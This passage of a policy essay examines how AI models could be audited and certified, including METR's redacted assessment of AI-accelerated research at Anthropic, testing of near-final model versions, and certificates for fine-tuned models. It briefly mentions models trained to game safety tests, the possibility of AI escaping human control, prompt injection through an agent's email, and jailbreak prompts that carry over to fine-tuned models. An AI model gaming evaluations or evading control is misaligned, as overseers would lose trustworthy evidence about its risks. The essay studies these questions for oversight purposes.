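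In the invented example, an auditor at AAL-1 might confirm the 45% score. At AAL-2, she might interview the testers and learn that another team had got 70% by giving the model tools. She could be sure that nobody had hidden such a result only at AAL-4. This application of the levels is an inference. A higher level means stronger evidence, but a buyer could easily think it means a safer model.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do this work because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They argue that companies shouldn't assess themselves, and that governments may lack the staff, expertise and speed to do all the checking. Auditors would need accreditation and would have to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contracts would stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and people moving between auditing and the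 AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

A separate "auditor of auditors", based on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation. A nonprofit would run it so that it could keep up with the industry, but the government would give final approval to its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and those organisations could gain work from the proposal. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, though the people who already do this kind of auditing are often the ones who understand it best.

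The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A hydrogen auditor can return once a year because an electrolyser changes slowly, but an AI auditor would need automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

A California bill, SB 813, shows how a state might license private certifiers. In its original 2025 form, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Such a benefit would encourage developers to apply, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent payment and repeat checks would matter as much as the licence. (Both points about incentives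 are inferences.)

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from tests of their models' behaviour, but they may have taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague to verify or disprove.

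Cotra therefore wants outside groups to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Developers could then learn from each other's safety work, which is hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists who don't profit from faster progress could form their own views, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from one too friendly to the company.

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and list preventing this among the most urgent challenges. They disagree with Cotra mainly about what the public needs to see. In their system, the auditor may withhold confidential evidence as long as readers have good reason to trust her conclusion. Cotra wants readers to be able to judge the evidence themselves. METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how difficult that can be.

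### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

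In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

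In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much scientifically, but that difference determined which side of the threshold the company appeared to be on.

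METR's broader investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided forecasts, interviews with staff, and data on its training runs, its use of computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Much of its evidence therefore came from the company's own records, which an energy auditor would rank below meter readings taken by a third party.

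Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 due to uncertainty in the scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

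METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but called this a subjective judgement. If the total speed-up was exactly twofold, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff felt the effect was much larger. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

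Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The evaluators wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and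 could not discuss.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported that it had found no clear bottlenecks, so readers have to trust this important finding without seeing the redacted analysis.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

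The reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor could copy a training method from a detailed account of why Anthropic's research sped up, and faster progress elsewhere might increase the risks that METR was investigating. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a redaction serves.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the evidence but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee. Anthropic had already accepted this principle by showing the material to METR. A committee of politicians might be more likely than METR to leak it and would probably need expert help to understand it, but both problems seem easier to solve than the lack of a second outside reader.

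### What outsiders can rely on

Readers of METR's assessment can be fairly confident that people with unusually good access reached the published conclusions, and they know where important evidence is missing. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's risk reports, in May and again in November, is some evidence that it wasn't just repeating what the company wanted to hear. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings, but this adds less than it might seem. Anthropic's chief executive had already used the speed of AI progress to argue for a slowdown, and rapid improvement could also appeal to investors in a company that was preparing to sell shares. (This assessment is an inference.)

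Readers can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A review also doesn't necessarily test the company's reasons for secrecy. In its updated review of the February risk report, METR said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence that the report relied on.

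This makes METR's independence especially important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges's blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written two months before METR's assessment came out, argued that METR falls well short of the standard for a financial auditor. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

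METR's later disagreements with Anthropic weaken the suggestion that METR can't act as a check. But Gyges' objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes still stands. An evaluator in that position can publish an uncomfortable finding, but it has to consider whether the company will give it access again. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, and a second evaluator could test whether METR's judgement was sound.

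Hydrogen audits are confidential too, but this matters less because the test is public. If an auditor reports that a plant's hydrogen cuts emissions by 75%, a buyer knows the formula behind that figure and the 70% pass mark. Another auditor with the same records should get nearly the same answer. METR had no such formula for deciding whether AI had dramatically accelerated research, so keeping the evidence confidential also concealed much of its reasoning.

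### Which safety steps can be measured?

Hydrogen regulators had a similar problem with additionality, which is whether a wind farm would have been built without the electrolyser. Nobody can observe this, so the regulators set conditions on the wind farm's age and subsidies, which an auditor can check from documents. The conditions will sometimes misclassify a particular wind farm, but they apply equally to every producer.

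Regulators could replace some judgements about AI safety in the same way. Instead of asking whether a developer tested a model thoroughly, they could require outside testers to have a minimum number of days with the final weights, and specify the tools and number of attempts. The table lists some possibilities. (These conditions, and the comparison with hydrogen, are inferences.)

| Safety step | What an auditor could measure | What would still need judgement |
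|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether testers used the released weights, the agreed tools and enough attempts | Whether the questions reflect the real danger |
| Keeping test questions out of training | Whether exact copies appear in the training record | Whether reworded versions gave the model the same help |
| Outside evaluation | How many days evaluators had before release, and which requests the developer refused | Whether the evaluators were competent and independent |
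| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | What share of their activity the monitoring covered | Whether the monitors would recognise harmful behaviour |
| Incident reporting | How long the developer took to report an incident | Whether an event was serious enough to report |
| Decision to release | Whether the score was below a limit published in advance | Whether the limit was low enough |

A measurable condition needs an agreed method of calculation as well as a numerical threshold. The EU's hydrogen rules set a threshold of 70% and specify which emissions count and how to calculate them. Anthropic's threshold of a factor of two lacks comparable detail, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. Anthropic could narrow that range by choosing an index, a baseline period and a method before it knew the results. This would make the condition easier to check,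 though the index might miss some kinds of progress.

A developer can also train a model to pass a fixed safety test by using questions much like those in it, a risk that doesn't arise when certifying hydrogen's emissions. Auditors would therefore need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, even though this would make scores harder to compare over time.

A useful certificate could keep the measurements separate from the expert's opinion. For the model in the invented example, it would give the 45% score, the number of attempts, the hash of the weights, and the fact that the model had no tools. An evaluator would then sign her opinion of the danger, state which evidence the developer had withheld from publication, and list the changes to the model that would make her opinion out of date. Accreditation bodies already bar auditing firms from certifying things that a scheme's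 rules didn't require them to check, so a certificate held to that standard could not call the model safe.

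## What should a training certificate be attached to, and could it be claimed twice?

Cancelling a guarantee of origin (GO) makes sense because energy can be used only once. If a wind farm produces 2,500 MWh, its certificates can support claims about only 2,500 MWh, so the registry cancels each one after use. A model, however, can be used by any number of companies without running out. Suppose a developer trains a model only on licensed books and publishes the weights, and 10,000 companies download them. All 10,000 can truthfully say that their model was trained only on licensed books. A registry that cancelled the certificate after the first company's claim would stop the other 9,999 from making the same true claim.

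Copying a model therefore doesn't cause double counting, and cancellation has no direct counterpart. The comparisons with energy certificates, here and below, are inferences. The danger is that someone will make the claim about a model it isn't true of. Other developers can fine-tune the model, merge its weights with another model's, compress it or train a new model to imitate its answers. The result may look enough like the original for a seller to use the original's certificate for it.

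Compute is an exception, because a chip-hour, like a megawatt-hour, can be used only once. Suppose a developer declares the same run of 7.2 million chip-hours to the auditors of two data centres. The chips at one of them could have been used for a secret run instead, which at 60% utilisation would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold. To prevent this, a registry would have to record which chips performed each run and count each run only once, much like cancelling a GO.

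### What a link to the file can and can't do

To stop a claim from being applied to other models, the certificate can include the hash of one exact file of weights, as Tan and colleagues propose. The hash of a customer's copy won't match if the seller has substituted another model or trained the certified one further.

A model file's hash also stops matching after a harmless change. Many developers compress models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The compressed file has a different hash, though the training data are the same. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants there, and 13 were compressed versions. If IBM had a data certificate that covered only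 its original file, it wouldn't cover those 13, though its claim would still be true of them. A second signed record could extend the claim to a compressed file by stating which original it came from. An auditor could check that record by repeating the compression, which takes far less computation than training.

A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model file, so she can't hash it. She has to trust that the company is running the certified model, unless secure hardware in its servers signs a statement confirming this.

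The same weights can also be safe in one product and less safe in another. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that work continuously and have their own computer and browser. OpenAI had already tested the model they run on, GPT-6 Astra, but it tested dots separately because a dot reads new emails all day, which gives attackers more chances to insert instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), early tests led the company to change its rules on when a dot must ask its user for confirmation. A certificate about data can be attached to the weights alone, but a safety certificate also has to specify the tools, instructions and safeguards used with them.

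### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers often finish testing a model before they finish training it. OpenAI (2024) reported some safety tests of the released version of o1, but it had run its dangerous-capability tests on a nearly final version, which outside experts had also tried to make misbehave. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and judged this change small enough for the earlier results to apply. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes a similar decision about a later model.

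The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had tested a substantially worse model than the one it released. If so, the tests would tend to understate the risk, because a weaker model is more likely to pass a test meant to show that it can't do something harmful. Better instruction-following could plausibly help a model through a long laboratory procedure. OpenAI did disclose which version it used for each test, so readers could allow for the difference.

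Testing everything again after each small change would be slow, and sometimes unnecessary. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version, the software around it and the run. In the earlier invented example, a model needed stronger safeguards if it scored above 60%. A score of 45% on a nearly final version would leave plenty of room for such variation, while a score of 58% would not. Further training could still change the score by more than the usual few points, so an auditor should repeat at least a sample of the questions on the released weights. (This rule is an inference.)

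Developers also use one model's test results to judge another. OpenAI skipped its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for the next-lower danger level. GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed under the limits on the demanding tests, so Luna probably would have too. But this assumes that a model that is weaker on one set of tests is also weaker on another, which isn't always true. Even among the four demanding tests, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two and worse on the other two. A certificate should state when a result is inferred from a different model.

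The EU's Code of Practice allows similar shortcuts. Developers don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A clearer case of substitution concerned performance, not safety. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick received a score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Meta had customised the scored version to appeal to human judges. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added the downloadable version to its rankings and changed its policies, according to its statement reproduced by Willison (2025). If the score had come with a hash of the tested model, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that their file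 was different.

### One certificate for a whole range

A developer could also certify its most carefully made model and let customers assume that the others are similar. Public cases of this are hard to find, perhaps because so few developers have a certificate. But a company's models can differ in how their training data was obtained. Scientific American notes that one team might license the data for an audio model while another trains a text model on unlicensed data.

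A single product can contain several models. An image generator may use one model to interpret the request and others to produce the picture, each trained on different data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* introduced a separate badge for such products. Companies that use the badge must tell users which parts of the product are certified and which aren't. The first two to use the badge were Jen, a music generator, and Kits AI, which makes audio tools.

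Models with similar names add to the confusion. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity danger on OpenAI's scale, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not. In one test, the models had to write working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol at most 5.5%, and Luna never. A certificate for "GPT-6" would be badly misleading if the auditor had tested only Luna.

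### Fine-tuned and merged models

Suppose a company downloads the model that learned only from licensed books and fine-tunes it on 100 pirated ones. The original certificate is still true of the original model, but the same claim would be false of the new one. Other claims survive fine-tuning better. (The table is an inference.)

| Claim about the original model | Does it hold for a model built from its weights? |
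|---|---|
| The training data included a particular book | Yes, because later training can't change what the first developer used |
| The training data included no pirated books | Only if the data for all later training, and for any merged model, also included none |
| Training used less than a certain amount of compute | Only if the total is still below that amount after adding later training and any merged models |
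| The model passed a safety test | Not without a new test or good evidence that the changes don't matter |
| The model failed a safety test | Probably, until somebody shows that the weakness is gone |

The last two rows differ because weaknesses tend to survive fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research on prompts designed to make a model misbehave. These prompts worked better on a fine-tuned model when they were developed on its base model than when they were developed on an unrelated model.

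EU rules on when a modified model becomes a new one would be far too loose for certificates. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's own later training never creates a new model. Another company's fine-tuning on 100 books wouldn't create one either, because it would use far less compute than the threshold of a third of the original. Such fine-tuning can still matter for safety. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases where fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly changed what a model could do.

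A better rule would be to give each modified model its own short certificate, which covers only the new training and names the certificate of the model it started from. A buyer could then trace the certificates back to the original model. The technology for this partly exists, because the signed records that Vandendriessche and colleagues produce already include a hash of the starting model. Tests of whether one model was derived from another could help catch a developer that hid its starting model.

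Experience with open-source licences suggests that many of these chains would break. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. It focused on those with "permissive" licences, which let anyone reuse the work as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Nearly 96% of the models labelled with such a licence lacked its text. Even when a dataset came with both the text and the notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the dataset's notice. When a model came with both, fewer than 6% of the applications that used it kept the model's notice.

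Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of models to the next, at times contrary to the original terms. Granite's family already spans five generations, so a buyer of the latest model could see a generous licence that the original developer never granted. This is probably the best-documented example of a claim spreading too far among modified models, although it concerns the right to use a model, not how it was trained.

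### Training on another model's outputs

A chain based on weights does not record when one model learns by imitating another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. If a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, the new model reuses none of the older one's weights, so the older model would not appear among its ancestors.

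Adobe, for example, launched its image generator Firefly in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to competitors such as Midjourney that were trained on images collected from across the internet. It said it had trained Firefly mainly on licensed images from its own stock library. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that some of the training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney. The AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

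The Decoder considered Adobe's statement technically correct, since the AI images were in its library, but not fully transparent. Adobe's right to use each image didn't extend to the pictures Midjourney had learned from, and a customer who chose Firefly to avoid unlicensed art would want to know about them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet thought the AI images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, but that they undermined the idea that it was different from its competitors.

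Firefly would apparently fail Fairly Trained's test, which applies the same licensing conditions to any model that generates synthetic training data. That rule is clear, but it becomes hard to follow for a developer that collects text from the web, where nobody can identify every page that an AI wrote. A workable certificate might list the models whose outputs the developer deliberately generated or bought, and estimate how much other AI-written material the data contain. (Both points are inferences.)

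### Could a developer sell 30% of a model as licensed?

Chain-of-custody models from energy offer another way to handle mixed data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of them licensed, and sells a billion answers a month. Under mass balance, it could sell 300 million of those answers as "licensed", perhaps at a higher price to law firms, while other customers would get answers from the same model without the label.

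For gas, this kind of claim is true in total. If 30% of the gas in a pipe is renewable, then 30% of what the customers burn is renewable. The claim isn't true for the model, even in total. All 10 trillion tokens shaped the weights, and every answer depends on those weights, including those the law firms receive, so no answer comes from licensed data alone.

The harm isn't divisible in the same way either. Replacing 30% of the fossil gas in a pipe avoids roughly 30% of the emissions, whoever pays for it, but paying some publishers doesn't help an author whose book the developer pirated.

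Mass balance would also be a poor limit on sales. A biogas producer that has sold 30 MWh has to make more gas before it can sell more, but the AI developer could double its sales to 2 billion answers and label 600 million of them as licensed without paying for more text. It could also raise the percentage by training on the licensed texts three times and on everything else once. The licensed texts would then account for 9 of 16 trillion tokens, or 56%.

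The developer could argue that the higher price would pay for more licences, just as a premium for renewable gas is supposed to finance more of it. That might be a good use of the money, but an honest developer would then label the product as funding licences and make no claim about the answers the customer receives.

Book and claim would be even worse, because a company could buy "licensed data" certificates for a model that used no licensed data. The equivalent of a separate pipe works for data, as in Fairly Trained's all-or-nothing rule. A developer with mixed data could still publish the 30% figure, as long as it described the whole model and each text was counted only once.

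### What should buyers assume about uncertified models?

European countries can calculate a residual mix for uncertified electricity because they know the total generated from each source. Nobody has a similar total for AI models, so buyers and regulators would have to choose what to presume. (The rest of this discussion is an inference.)

Certifying models trained only on licensed data lowers the share of such models among those left uncertified. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, if 40 were trained only on licensed data and 30 of those are certified, only 10 of the remaining 70 are fully licensed. The share falls from 40% of the whole group to 14% of the uncertified models, even though those 10 models haven't changed. Icelandic factories were in a similar position when foreign buyers bought the GOs for their local hydropower.

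If buyers presumed that uncertified models were fully licensed, they would be wrong about 60 of the 70, and developers would have little reason to seek a certificate. Presuming that uncertified models used unlicensed data would encourage certification, as would the proposal to treat uncertified electricity as fossil. But buyers would then be falsely accusing the developers of the other 10, which is more serious than giving a factory a higher emissions figure.

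"Unknown" is accurate for all 70, and a buyer can still investigate. For example, the automatic gate that Tan and colleagues propose would record what evidence a quarantined model lacks so that its supplier can provide it.

The label would need clear consequences, because buyers who lack information tend to rely on what they already believe, as Norwegian customers probably did with electricity of "unknown origin". A hospital's purchasing rules could, for example, allow staff to experiment with a model of unknown origin but forbid them from using it on patients until somebody has reviewed it.

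Certification would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. Fairly Trained's lowest first-year cost, $650, is more than 3% of revenue for a developer that earns $20,000, while its highest is less than 0.07% for a company that earns over $10 million. Many open models bring in no revenue. If the developers of all 146 Granite descendants each had to pay the lowest fee, they would owe almost $95,000 in total in the first year, even though many of them just compressed or adjusted a model that somebody else trained.

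A small developer that fine-tunes a published model can keep perfect records of its own work, but its model will still be labeled "unknown" if the original developer won't disclose its data. Developers who publish their data openly could also get the same label as those who reveal nothing, because they can't afford an audit.

An intermediate status would reduce this unfairness. A developer that published its data sources and training records could have its model listed for free as "disclosed but not audited". Compressed copies could keep the original's status if someone had confirmed that they were made from it. A central fund, like the one that paid auditors in Gujarat, could pay for audits of widely used open models.

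While at most a few dozen models are certified, almost every model on the market would be "unknown", so the lack of a certificate would be very weak evidence about a particular developer. Regulators could at first use the label only for information, then restrict "unknown" models in sensitive uses once an honest small developer could realistically get a better status.
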